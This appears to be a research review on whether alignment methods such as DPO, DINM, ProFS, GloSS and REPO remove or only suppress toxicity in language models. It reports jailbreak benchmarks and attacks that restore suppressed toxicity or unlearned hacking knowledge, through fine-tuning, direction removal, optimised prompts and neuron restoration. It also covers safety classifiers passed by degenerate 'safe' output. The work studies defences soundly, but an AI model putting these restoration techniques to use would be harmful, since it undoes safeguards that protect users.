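To test the method, Wang and colleagues built SafeEdit, a benchmark that combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 jailbreak prompts. After each edit, they tested the model on the question alone and on versions with a different jailbreak prompt, a different question, or both. A classifier that was about 97% accurate labeled the answers as safe or unsafe. Averaged over these four variations, editing with one training example raised the share of safe answers from 43.51% to 86.74% in Llama2-7B-Chat and from 47.30% to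 96.84% in Mistral-7B.

But the appended sentence accounts for a good part of it. The paper's ablations give these averages over the same four variations:

| | Llama2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Appended sentence only | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| Edited weights only | 77.7% | 75.7% |
| Both (DINM) | 86.7% | 96.8% |
| Both, but editing a random layer | 76.0% | 67.2% |

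The sentence alone produced about half of the improvement in each model. Layer choice also mattered, especially in Mistral, where editing a random layer gave worse results than not editing.

The chosen layer isn't necessarily where toxicity is stored. GPT-4 wrote the safe answers under instructions to begin with an apology and a refusal, so the distance between the two states partly measures the difference between refusing and complying. The norm of the residual stream also tends to grow as layers add to it, which would favour later layers when raw distances are compared.

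### Whether the edit erased anything

Wang and colleagues say that DINM attempts to erase toxic regions, whereas DPO and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) bypass them. They compared the three methods in Mistral-7B, using a probe to measure the toxicity of the value matrix and also measuring how far its inputs shifted. SFT and DPO left the matrix about as toxic as before but shifted its inputs considerably. DINM reduced the matrix's toxicity by 2.72% without shifting its inputs.

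DINM's zero shift follows from its method. The input to a value matrix depends on the text and on the weights of the earlier layers and the first half of the same MLP layer. DINM freezes all of those weights, so the input cannot change on the same text, whatever behavior the procedure is used to teach. SFT and DPO could change the earlier layers, so a shift in their case is unsurprising.

If the probe is accurate, the 2.72% reduction left more than 97% of the measured toxicity in the edited matrix, and the other layers did not change. Such a small reduction is unlikely to explain why the share of safe answers doubled. The edit probably added something new to the matrix's output. The loss rewards the safe answer and has no term for toxic content, so gradient descent adds to each active value vector a little of whatever direction makes a refusal more probable. This can leave the old content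 in place.

The side effects fit this explanation. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, edited models usually apologised and declined to give an opinion. Wang and colleagues themselves call the mechanism "hypothetical".

The comparison with DPO also needs some care. On a separate test set, Mistral gave 97.1% safe answers after DINM and 93.7% after DPO. DINM reduced the model's accuracy on trivia questions from 51.2% to 42.9%, while DPO reduced it to 6.1%. DINM therefore did much less damage than DPO did here, but a DPO model this badly damaged is weak evidence of what DPO can do.

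### Safe answers that are only repetition

Wang and colleagues noticed that edited models tended to repeat themselves. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this happens and finds that many of the "safe" answers are degenerate text. In one example, the reply to a request for help hacking a cash machine is the word "Car" over and over. A safety classifier accepts this reply because it contains nothing harmful, a result the paper calls pseudo-detoxification.

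The team wrote a detector for extreme repetition, such as a single token filling most of the answer or a loop at the end. They then applied DINM to six models, using 50 requests from SafeEdit, with a fairly high learning rate (0.0005) and ten training steps. Unsafe answers nearly disappeared, but in most of the models severe repetition took their place. In a second experiment, with settings tuned for each model, they made ten edits in a row to the same model and tested it on all ten requests after each one:

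| Model | Single edits, strong setting | Ten edits in a row, tuned setting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Noticeable repetition | Failures fell steadily |
| Llama3-8B | Almost all answers repetitive | Severe repetition |
| Mistral-7B | Almost all answers repetitive | Severe repetition |
| Ministral-8B | Almost all answers repetitive | Little repetition, but more unsafe answers |
| Qwen2-7B | No noticeable repetition | Improved at first, worse after eight edits |
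| Qwen3-8B | Noticeable repetition | Severe repetition |

The middle column describes a harsh setting. For Mistral-7B, the setting with the fewest failures of both kinds used a tenth of that learning rate and two steps. So we can't tell from these results how many of the safe answers in the original DINM paper were repetition. But that paper's fluency score, which falls when a model repeats phrases, dropped from 5.34 to 4.58 for Mistral, which is consistent with more repetition.

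Dong and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of steps, and found that edits strong enough to eliminate unsafe answers also produced repetition, while weaker edits left many unsafe answers. Qwen2-7B was the exception. On 100 English requests, DINM cut its unsafe answers from 84 to 7 according to the team's automatic classifier, and from 88 to 3 according to two human annotators. Editing in English also reduced unsafe answers in Chinese, from 86 to 3 by the classifier's count. FT-M, a general editing method that doesn't look for a toxic layer, left 31 unsafe answers in English and 82 in Chinese when the team edited in the language of the requests.

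The other models did much worse across the nine languages tested, particularly in Bengali and Hindi, and edits made in English rarely protected them in other languages. If an edit had removed a shared source of harmful answers, we would expect it to work in every language. The failures suggest that in most models the edit instead linked a new response to requests that resemble the training example.

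### From toxic neurons to toxic directions

A more literal way to remove toxicity is to subtract it from the weights. Deleting toxic neurons, the obvious candidates, reduces toxicity only slightly. *Projecting Out the Malice* reports that switching off the 500 most toxic neurons lowered the toxicity score by 0.08 in GPT2-medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model, which agrees with what Yang and colleagues found.

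One reason is that neurons can produce a toxic push together even if none of them looks toxic alone. Suppose the residual stream had just two dimensions and the toxic direction was *u* = (1, 0). Take two neurons with these value vectors:

$$v_1 = (0.2,\ 0.9), \qquad v_2 = (0.2,\ -0.9)$$

Each has a cosine similarity of about 0.22 with *u*, so both would rank low in a search for toxic neurons. But if both fire with an activation of 1, they add up to (0.4, 0), which points exactly in the toxic direction. Projection deals with this by removing the component along *u* from every value vector:

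$$v' = v - (u \cdot v)\,u$$

The two vectors become (0, 0.9) and (0, −0.9), so no combination of activations can make them push along *u*. A neuron with a negative activation, which a search for toxic vectors would also miss, can't push along *u* either.

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, turned this into a method called ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces). They ran the model on 500 of Lee and colleagues' text pairs and, for each pair, subtracted its internal state for the harmless text from its state for the toxic one. The differences form a matrix *T* at each layer, with one row per pair. If the two texts in a pair share a topic, the topic should mostly cancel. They then removed the direction of the average harmless state from *T*, used singular value decomposition to find the main remaining directions, and projected the top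 ones out of the value vectors in the middle and later layers. They removed two directions per layer from GPT-2 and ten from larger models.

In layer 14 of GPT-2, the first two directions promote obscenities, the third promotes "disclaimer" and "Opinion", and the fourth promotes words like "nation" and "globalization". The toxic directions in that layer are therefore few and fairly easy to recognise, but removing one too many would start to delete something else. The averaging step also guards against unintended deletion by protecting the average harmless state, which promotes commas and words like "and" and "the". When Uppaal and colleagues skipped this step, the toxicity score fell to 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the full method, but perplexity rose from 32.5 to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense, which is another form of pseudo-detoxification.

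The full ProFS method lowered GPT2-medium's toxicity score on the challenge prompts from 0.48 to 0.27, while DPO lowered it to 0.36. ProFS also raised the model's perplexity by 9%, whereas DPO barely changed it. But this DPO model was trained on only 2,000 pairs. Lee and colleagues trained theirs on more than three times as many and got a larger reduction than ProFS did here, though they used a different scorer. The result is good evidence that ProFS needs less data than DPO, but weak evidence that it removes more toxicity.

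ProFS works about as well when half of the training pairs have the toxic and harmless labels the wrong way round. The directions depend only on

$$T^\top T = \sum_i t_i t_i^\top$$

where *t* is the row for one pair. Swapping the labels turns *t* into −*t*, and the product stays the same. This makes the method robust, but it also means that the decomposition doesn't know which end of a direction is toxic. Projection removes both ends. Neurons that had been pushing the stream away from toxicity lose that ability along with the rest, whereas DPO, on the account of Yang and colleagues, makes their push stronger.

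Uppaal and colleagues describe ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step. They calculated DPO's gradient *G* for the value matrices at the start of training and measured how much of it lies in the toxic subspace, the set of directions that ProFS removes. With *P* as the projection onto that subspace, the share is

$$\frac{\lVert P G \rVert}{\lVert G \rVert}$$

For a random matrix and two directions out of 1,024, this share would be about √(2/1024), or 4%. The share for DPO was well above that, and it grew with the number of training pairs and in later layers. So DPO starts by moving the weights in roughly the direction that ProFS removes, but it moves them only a little because its loss becomes low long before the toxic component reaches zero.

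### One toxic subspace for the whole network

ProFS extracts toxic directions from each layer separately. *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that the directions extracted this way are often not toxic. In GPT2-medium, the main direction in the first layer promotes "Painter" and "proper", and those in the last layer promote single letters and common words. Only directions from the middle layers reliably promote obscenities.

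The GloSS method (Global Toxic Subspace Suppression) pools candidate directions from all layers. It scores each direction by how many of its top words appear on a list of bad words, keeps the high scorers, and reduces them to a few principal components. It then projects the single subspace spanned by these components out of the value vectors from a chosen layer onward.

They offer two arguments that toxic directions are shared across layers. The first is convincing: the five highest-scoring directions, which come from layers 14 to 21, are nearly identical, with cosine similarities close to 1. For the second, they added 100 times the direction *d* from layer 14 to the average state *x* of the first and last layers, and the top words for those states became obscene. But the score of a word with embedding *e* is then

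$$e \cdot (x + 100\,d) = e \cdot x + 100\,(e \cdot d)$$

The multiplier is so large that the second term dominates. The word list is therefore the list for *d*, and it would be the same in any layer, whether or not that layer uses the direction.

The detoxification results are stronger evidence:

| Toxicity on the challenge prompts | GPT2-medium | GPT-J-6B | OPT-6.7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
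| Original model | 0.480 | 0.453 | 0.465 | 0.425 |
| DPO (2,000 pairs) | 0.363 | 0.437 | 0.453 | 0.364 |
| ProFS (500 pairs) | 0.268 | 0.374 | 0.435 | 0.304 |
| GloSS (500 pairs) | 0.208 | 0.283 | 0.352 | 0.271 |
| Dimensions removed by GloSS | 4 of 1,024 | 5 of 4,096 | 21 of 4,096 | 45 of 4,096 |

Removing a random subspace of the same size hardly reduced toxicity, and sometimes increased it, so the benefit comes from these particular directions. The DPO row is less reliable, because *Projecting Out the Malice*, the January 2026 follow-up by the same group, reports that DPO lowers GPT-J's toxicity score to 0.367, against 0.437 here.

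The follow-up tested six models with up to 14 billion parameters and cut toxicity by 38% to 54% by removing a subspace of 5 to 14 dimensions. The subspace is this small partly because the method keeps only the directions with the most bad words and then compresses them. Roughly half of the toxicity score remained, so the subspace can't be the whole source. Attention steps, the earlier MLP layers and the token embeddings can still write along the removed directions. Extending the projection to the early layers is risky because they do so much else. In Mistral-7B, perplexity was 9.7 when the projection started at layer 3 and 231.7 when it started at layer 2.

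The list of bad words also limits what the method can find. One prompt begins an account of a sexual assault. The original Qwen3-14B continued it in explicit terms, while the edited model wrote that the man pulled the woman towards him and tried to kiss her. The toxicity score fell from 0.986 to 0.172, although the subject had changed much less than the vocabulary.

Projection comes closer to removal than DINM does. In each edited layer of GPT2-medium, GloSS's projection deletes four numbers per neuron, 16,384 in all, that set how much the neuron writes along each toxic direction. No prompt can restore them, and the edited Qwen3 models stayed much less toxic than the originals under two kinds of automated jailbreak attack. But further training might restore the behaviour without recovering those numbers. The key vectors that respond to toxic contexts are unchanged, and the embeddings still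 turn the same directions into obscenities. Training would only have to make a few neurons that already fire in toxic contexts write along those directions again. The follow-up paper did not test whether further training restores the toxicity.

### Training on what a classifier can detect

Sepahvand and colleagues tested whether toxicity can be removed with REPO (Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization), which trains the whole model so that its internal states no longer indicate whether a text is toxic. It uses the same kind of text pairs as DPO but a different loss.

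One part of the loss, the retain loss, applies to the harmless texts. At every token it compares the model's predictions with those of a frozen copy of the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_{\le t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_{\le t})\big)$$

Here *s* is a harmless text of *n* tokens, including its prompt. The other part involves a second network, the discriminator, with a single hidden layer of 16 units. It reads the language model's state after the last layer, separately for each token, and estimates the probability *q* that the token comes from a toxic text. Its loss is the usual one for a classifier, with *y* equal to 1 for toxic texts and 0 for harmless ones:

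$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big[\,y \log q_t + (1-y)\log(1-q_t)\,\big]$$

The two networks train against each other. The discriminator adjusts its weights to make this loss small, while the language model adjusts its own to make the loss large and keep the retain loss small:

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}$$

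If the discriminator can only guess, *q* is 0.5 everywhere and its loss is log 2, about 0.69. Because the retain loss keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text the same, the states for toxic text have to move towards the harmless ones. The final state also determines the next word, so a model halfway through an insult should continue as if the text so far were harmless.

In GPT-2 small, REPO lowered the toxicity score on prompts like those in training from about 0.28 to 0.096, compared with 0.151 after DPO. On the challenge prompts, one REPO run lowered the score from 0.51 to 0.19 and left perplexity almost unchanged, at 28.2 compared with 28.0. The model also became much worse at predicting toxic text, with perplexity on toxic continuations rising from 18.1 to 70.8.

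Applying the discriminator to each token seems to matter. REPO changed the model's states mostly in the later layers and at the toxic words. When the team averaged the states over short segments before passing them to the discriminator, the changes spread to neighbouring words and the trade-off between toxicity and ordinary ability got worse.

### What it means to fool the discriminator

Two kinds of state can still differ when a discriminator fails to tell them apart. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and a text is toxic exactly when the two numbers are equal. A network with a couple of hidden units could use these numbers to classify the text correctly. But if all four combinations are equally common, a linear classifier of the probe's type can do no better than output 0.5 every time.

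REPO's ablation suggests that this is a practical concern. GPT-2 small ended with a toxicity score of 0.240 on the challenge prompts when trained with a linear discriminator, and 0.191 with the 16-unit network. The larger discriminator probably detected differences that the linear one missed, and an even larger one might detect more. Sepahvand and colleagues do not report training a new classifier on the finished model to check for remaining differences. Their discriminator also read only the last layer's output, so earlier layers could keep information about toxicity as long as the discriminator could not detect it in that output.

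After REPO training, the key and value vectors of the 2,000 neurons most aligned with the toxicity probe had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the originals, only slightly lower than after DPO. How strongly the neurons fired changed considerably more than with DPO, and the REPO paper's appendix attributes the effect mainly to these activations. Lee and colleagues took the same pattern, intact toxic vectors with altered activations, as evidence that DPO bypasses toxicity. By that standard, REPO also bypasses toxicity, though more thoroughly.

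REPO changed the weights as a whole more than DPO did, especially from the middle of the network onward. Part of this may be due to REPO's learning rate, which was five times DPO's in GPT2-medium and Gemma-2B. A high learning rate can't explain REPO's success by itself, because two other methods used the same rate or a higher one in GPT2-medium and did worse.

### How much toxicity came back after REPO

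Sepahvand and colleagues attacked the detoxified models in four ways. They fine-tuned them for three passes over just 10 toxic examples, or over harmless examples only. In a third attack, they computed the average difference between the original and detoxified models' states in each layer, and removed that direction while the detoxified model was writing. In the last, they searched for a prompt that would make the detoxified model's internal states resemble the original's. The toxicity scores on the challenge prompts were:

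| | GPT2-medium, REPO | GPT2-medium, DPO | Gemma-2B, REPO | Gemma-2B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| After detoxification | 0.206 | 0.224 | 0.215 | 0.244 |
| Fine-tuned on 10 toxic examples | 0.294 | 0.357 | 0.257 | 0.304 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless examples | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.216 | 0.304 |
| One direction removed per layer | 0.308 | 0.315 | 0.217 | 0.248 |
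| Optimised prompt | 0.208 | 0.660 | 0.217 | 0.269 |

REPO held up better than DPO in every row. The difference is clearest in the last row, where a prompt made the DPO version of GPT2-medium more toxic than the original model but had almost no effect on the REPO version. After fine-tuning on 10 toxic examples, the REPO version of GPT2-medium regained 29% of the toxicity it had lost, while the DPO version regained 46%. For Gemma-2B, the figures were 15% and 25%.

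On prompts like those in the training data, the gap in relearning between REPO and DPO nearly disappears. Relearning raised the toxicity score by 0.053 after REPO and 0.056 after DPO in GPT2-medium, and by 0.025 and 0.023 in Gemma-2B. REPO's final score was lower because its starting score was lower.

The attack that removes one direction per layer is the most informative about what REPO left behind, because it involves no training and so can't teach the model anything. In GPT2-medium, it restored a third of the toxicity that REPO had taken away, about the same proportion as for DPO. The components that produce toxic text must therefore have survived to a considerable extent, and REPO worked partly by adding an offset that suppressed their effect. In Gemma-2B, the same attack did almost nothing. This is the best evidence in these experiments for something like removal, although removing one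 direction per layer may have been too simple to undo REPO's changes in the larger model.

Sepahvand and colleagues had no control model that had never seen toxic text, so it is unclear whether a recovery of 15% is a remnant of the old ability or ordinary learning of a new one. They expect the method to scale, but they tested it only on base models with up to about 2 billion parameters, none of which had safety training. They chose small models so that they could examine every layer and token.

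## What weight comparisons, probes and patching can prove

REPO leaves the toxic vectors almost as unchanged as DPO does, yet the REPO models were harder to make toxic again. Two training methods can therefore both keep the weights close to the originals and still have quite different outcomes. Probes and patching also have limits, and some of the disagreement between studies comes from treating one kind of evidence as another.

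### What a similarity of 0.99 allows

For two vectors of equal length, cosine similarity determines how far apart they are:

$$\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert}=\sqrt{2\,(1-\cos(a,b))}$$

Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are separated by 14% of that length, or an angle of about 8 degrees. This is a large change in GPT2-medium's 1,024-dimensional residual stream, where the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 0.03 in size. A value vector with a cosine of 0.03 to the toxicity probe could turn 8 degrees and end at −0.11, going from faintly toxic to clearly anti-toxic while still counting as unchanged. A strongly toxic vector that began at 0.30 could drop to 0.16.

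DPO probably moved GPT2-medium's vectors much less than this. Lee and colleagues give 0.99 as a lower bound, and they used a tiny learning rate. They also report an average "norm difference" below 0.00001, but it is unclear what this measures. If it were the distance between the old and new vectors, a typical entry would have moved by less than a third of one ordinary update, which is hard to believe after some 1,700 updates. If it is the difference between the vectors' lengths, it doesn't measure a change of direction. Each vector's dot product with the probe before and after training would be more useful.

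Small changes can also have large effects. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proposes that alignment depends on a few directions in the weights to which the model is unusually sensitive. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes these directions with the Fisher information matrix *F*, which relates a small weight change δ to the change in the model's output probabilities:

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

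A step of length 0.01 in the weights changes the output by 0.00005 along a direction where *F* is 1, and by 0.5 along one where *F* is 10,000. Measuring only how far the weights moved can't distinguish the two steps.

### What other training does to the weights

If teaching a model an entirely new skill also left its weights 99% similar to the originals, we could not conclude anything specific about toxicity from the similarity after DPO.

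The weight counts from Mukherjee and colleagues come closest to such a baseline. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model. Reinforcement learning on maths left 80.8% unchanged in the Math-Shepherd model and 68.5% in DeepSeekMath. Even this comparison is loose, because the models had different starting points and the result depends on what counts as unchanged. Lowering the threshold for a change from 0.00001 to 0.00000001 reduces the unchanged share to 76.0% for DPO and 52.5% for Math-Shepherd.

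The results for internal states are similar. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared a model's activations before and after training on four kinds of data: maths problems, tool use, jailbreak prompts and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.96 for all four, but the features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from the same activations had a similarity as low as 0.557.

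Both numbers can be right. Suppose a state has a large component of 10 that is the same for every text, and a small component of 1 that carries the meaning. If training reverses the small component, the state goes from (10, 1) to (10, −1), and the cosine between the two states is still 0.98. The autoencoder may make the change look larger than it is, though, because it learned its features before the fine-tuning, and a sparse feature can switch off abruptly after a slight shift.

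Other work finds that how far training moves a model is a poor guide to what the model can do. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, reinforcement learning moved a model's internal states six to seven times less than full fine-tuning but produced the more capable model. *SRAF* (2025) tested fingerprints, which are prompts meant to draw a telltale response from a model and from anything later built on it. The maths model WizardMath seldom gave the response, although its weights were close to its parent's. Another descendant gave it more reliably than two models whose weights were closer to the parent's.

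The weights can also change a great deal while much of the original model survives. *REEF* (2024) used a weight-based score to measure how similar descendants of Llama-2-7B were to the original. The score fell to 0.50 after further training on 13 billion tokens. Code Llama, a programming model trained on 500 billion further tokens, scored 0.26 but still writes ordinary English. A low score therefore would not prove that alignment training removed toxicity, just as a high score does not prove that training bypassed it.

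*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports that groups of problematic words that stand out in the output layer of base models are still there after training with human feedback. It explains this with a theorem that adding a small change to a large matrix is unlikely to rotate its main directions much. The theorem applies whatever the training was for, so we should expect those word groups to persist after training on algebra too, and their persistence after alignment training needs to be compared with that baseline.

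A run in which GPT2-medium learns something new from the same number of text pairs at the same learning rate would settle the question for toxicity, but neither Lee and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report one. Their weight comparisons rule out only the simplest form of removal, deletion of the toxic value vectors, because those vectors still promote the same obscenities after training. The comparisons don't show whether the model still relies on those vectors.

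### Recognising toxicity and producing it

A chat model that refuses a request for insults has to recognise what the request is for, so well-aligned models may represent toxicity more clearly than base models do. Orgad and colleagues found that deleting weights that harmful answers depend on left this recognition largely intact. Therefore, if a probe detects toxicity after alignment, that is not evidence that training bypassed the learned toxicity instead of removing it.

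The link between a probe and behaviour can be loose, as an example from another subject shows. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a probe to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test of its behaviour. In the OLMo models, the probe's direction was nearly identical after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reasoning training, with cosines of at least 0.998. But its scores barely tracked those that a separate judge gave for the same prompts, with rank correlations of at most 0.05 in the base models and 0.15 in the final ones.

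Probe directions are not always this stable. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) trained probes to separate reasoning from memorisation before and after reinforcement learning. Both probes separated the two perfectly, but their directions had an average cosine of only 0.44. When two groups are easy to separate, many directions can separate them, so two probes could differ even if the model had not changed. But the difference between the two groups' average states has only one direction, and it changed just as much, with an average cosine of 0.45.

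Yang and colleagues project both the original and the DPO model onto a single probe vector, so if DPO rotated the toxic direction, some of the apparent fall in toxicity along the old direction would be an artefact. The OLMo result suggests that DPO causes little rotation, at least when it follows supervised fine-tuning. However, the base OLMo models' directions had cosines of only 0.72 and 0.83 with those of their later versions, and the toxicity experiments applied DPO directly to base models. Fitting a second probe to the DPO model would show whether rotation affected the measurements.

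### One probe in two roles

Lee and colleagues used the same probe to steer the toxic training texts and to pick out toxic neurons. The probe's rating of a text rises fastest when the averaged state moves in this direction:

$$\nabla_{\bar{x}} \log P(\text{toxic}) = (1-P)\,W$$

The rejected texts are roughly what GPT-2 writes when something pushes its state along *W*. DPO makes those texts less likely, and the researchers look for its effect in the neurons whose value vectors point along *W*.

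This may have exaggerated the drop in toxic neurons' activations, but it slightly strengthens the evidence that the toxic vectors survived training. If the training data put extra pressure on exactly these vectors and they still hardly changed, poorly targeted data can't explain the result.

In the later study, Yang and colleagues trained all four models on the same pairs, which GPT-2 had generated under the guidance of its own probe, but fitted a new probe to each model to find its toxic neurons. GPT2-medium was the only model for which essentially the same probe direction guided the texts and identified the neurons. It was also the model in which toxic neurons explained the largest share of DPO's effect. We would expect this if the shared probe had inflated the result, but it is only a partial check because the models differ in many other ways.

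### Why neurons can restore more than they explain

Lee and colleagues amplified seven toxic neurons in GPT2-medium after DPO, which restored all of the toxicity. Yang and colleagues patched 256 toxic neurons in the same model and reproduced less than a quarter of DPO's effect. These results are compatible because amplification tests whether toxic neurons can produce toxic text, while patching measures how much of the drop in toxicity comes from DPO's changes to them.

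Suppose that a model's toxicity is just the sum of a push from its toxic neurons and a push from everything else:

| | Toxic neurons | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| After DPO | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Original model, toxic neurons patched to their DPO level | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| DPO model, toxic neurons amplified sevenfold | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

In this example, patching accounts for 0.1 of the 0.6 that DPO removed, or 17%. Amplification restores the full 0.6 by driving the neurons to more than three times their original strength. In the Llama2 test, Lee and colleagues likewise set the gates of eight toxic neurons to 1, well above the average gate values they plot for the original model.

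A third experiment would connect the two by returning the toxic neurons in the DPO model to the activations they had before training, and no higher. Neither team reports doing this for toxicity, but there is a close parallel in work on unlearning, which trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. According to a Chinese news report on their work, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state in several of these models made some of the suppressed answers the top choice again. Restoring neurons this way is better evidence of bypass than amplifying them, because it only gives the model back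 something it once had.

### Thresholds and averages

The sum in the table is too simple, because generating text also involves selecting tokens. Yang and colleagues had their models pick the most probable token every time, so a swear word appears only if it ranks first, and a shift that leaves it there has no immediate effect on the text.

In a hypothetical model, two groups of neurons each add 0.5 to an obscenity's score, and the obscenity needs 0.6 to beat a harmless word. DPO halves both contributions, so the total drops from 1.0 to 0.5 and the harmless word appears. Patching one group's halved contribution into the original model gives a total of 0.75. The obscenity still wins, so the group seems to explain 0% of DPO's effect. Restoring that group's original contribution in the DPO model also gives 0.75, and the obscenity returns, so the same group seems to explain 100%.

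A low percentage from patching in one direction therefore does not prove that toxic neurons are unimportant. Yang and colleagues argue that patching captures the interactions between toxic neurons and others, but it captures them only with the other neurons in their original state. Patching in both directions would help, as would measuring the log-probability of toxic words, which changes smoothly. Thresholds seem unlikely to explain the whole result, since the scores are averages over 1,199 prompts, and in some of them the obscenity would be only slightly more likely than another word.

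Patching a neuron with its average activation also erases its rare strong activations, which may account for most of its effect on the model's output. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP neurons on each token. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

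If the same were true of toxicity, the many tiny shifts that Yang and colleagues describe could hardly matter, and their patch would have worked mainly by erasing the bursts. But a small rise in the average loss could hide a large effect on toxic words, which are rare in ordinary text. Smaller models also seem to need a larger share of their weak neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open models needed to keep when each was allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. It was 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 21.5% in the largest.

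An experiment could avoid averages by running both models on the same toxic text and copying activations from the DPO model into the original, token by token. The patched neuron would then still activate strongly on every token where it did so in the DPO model.

### What counts as a part of the model

The studies also cut the network into different pieces. Some of their claims about whether toxicity is "localised" or "distributed" depend on that choice:

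| Study | Unit | Method | Models | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Neuron | Compare vectors, then amplify toxic neurons | GPT2-medium, Llama2-7B | Toxic vectors remain, and amplifying them restores all or part of the toxicity |
| Yang and colleagues | Neuron, singly and in large groups | Patch in average activations | GPT2-medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B | Toxic neurons explain 2.5–24% of DPO's effect; four large groups reproduce most or all of it |
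| Chaudhury | Layer | Copy a layer's state from the tuned model | Llama-3.2-1B | The effect on preferences peaks in the middle layers |
| Wang and colleagues | One layer's value matrix | Edit with a single example | Llama2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B | More safe answers, but most of the measured toxicity stays in the matrix |
| Duan and colleagues | Subspace of the residual stream | Project it out of the value vectors | GPT2-medium, GPT-J-6B, OPT-6.7B, Mistral-7B | Removing 4 to 45 directions cuts toxicity by 24–57% |
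| Ponkshe and colleagues | Subspace of the weights | Keep only part of a fine-tuning change | Five Llama and Qwen models | No subspace separates harm from ordinary ability |
| Orgad and colleagues | Individual weight | Delete weights that support harmful answers | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and 32B | Deleting about 0.001% or less sharply reduces harmful answers |
| Sepahvand and colleagues | Whole model | Train against a classifier | GPT-2 small and medium, Gemma-2B | Toxicity falls further than with DPO, and part of it can return |

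How much of a model an edit changes depends on whether we count directions, weights or neurons. For example, removing one direction from a layer's value vectors changes nearly every weight in the matrix that holds them. Orgad and colleagues deleted few weights, but those weights are spread across so many layers and neurons that a study of whole neurons might find nothing unusual.

Finding the weights that a behaviour depends on also doesn't guarantee that freezing them will preserve the behaviour during later training. Ponkshe and colleagues cite earlier work that located small groups of weights whose removal weakened a model's alignment. Freezing those weights during fine-tuning did not protect the alignment, presumably because fine-tuning could weaken it by changing other weights.

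### The argument over single neurons

Much of this research assumes that individual neurons are sensible units to study, which most interpretability researchers doubted for several years. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. Yang and colleagues make this objection to the original bypass account, which treats each toxic neuron as having a single meaning.

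In October 2026, Cammarata challenged that view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so most neurons have two. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job.

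More systematic evidence followed in November. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons were polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases.

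This mostly helps the toxicity research, because Lee and colleagues chose neurons by what they write, not by what makes them fire. The idea of poles also fits Yang and colleagues' results, since a neuron that promotes "maniac" only when its activation is negative has a toxic pole.

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, quotes two sceptics of the new view. Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood. Measurements by inneratom-ai give a more specific reason for doubt. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a greater number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. So even if each neuron is readable, the whole computation may still be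 far too big to follow.

But a neuron can be interpretable even if the behaviour it relates to depends on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of them represent something related to the fact. Toxicity could work the same way. If Cammarata is right, the label "toxic neuron" is more trustworthy, but the patching results still hold, and toxic neurons would still explain only a small part of what DPO does.

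### Tests that would establish removal

Tests other than relearning also need a control model pretrained on little or no toxic text. Without one, almost any test can wrongly suggest that a model retains learned toxicity. For example, pushing activations far enough towards the embeddings of obscene words will make any model produce those words, even one that has never seen an insult used in a sentence.

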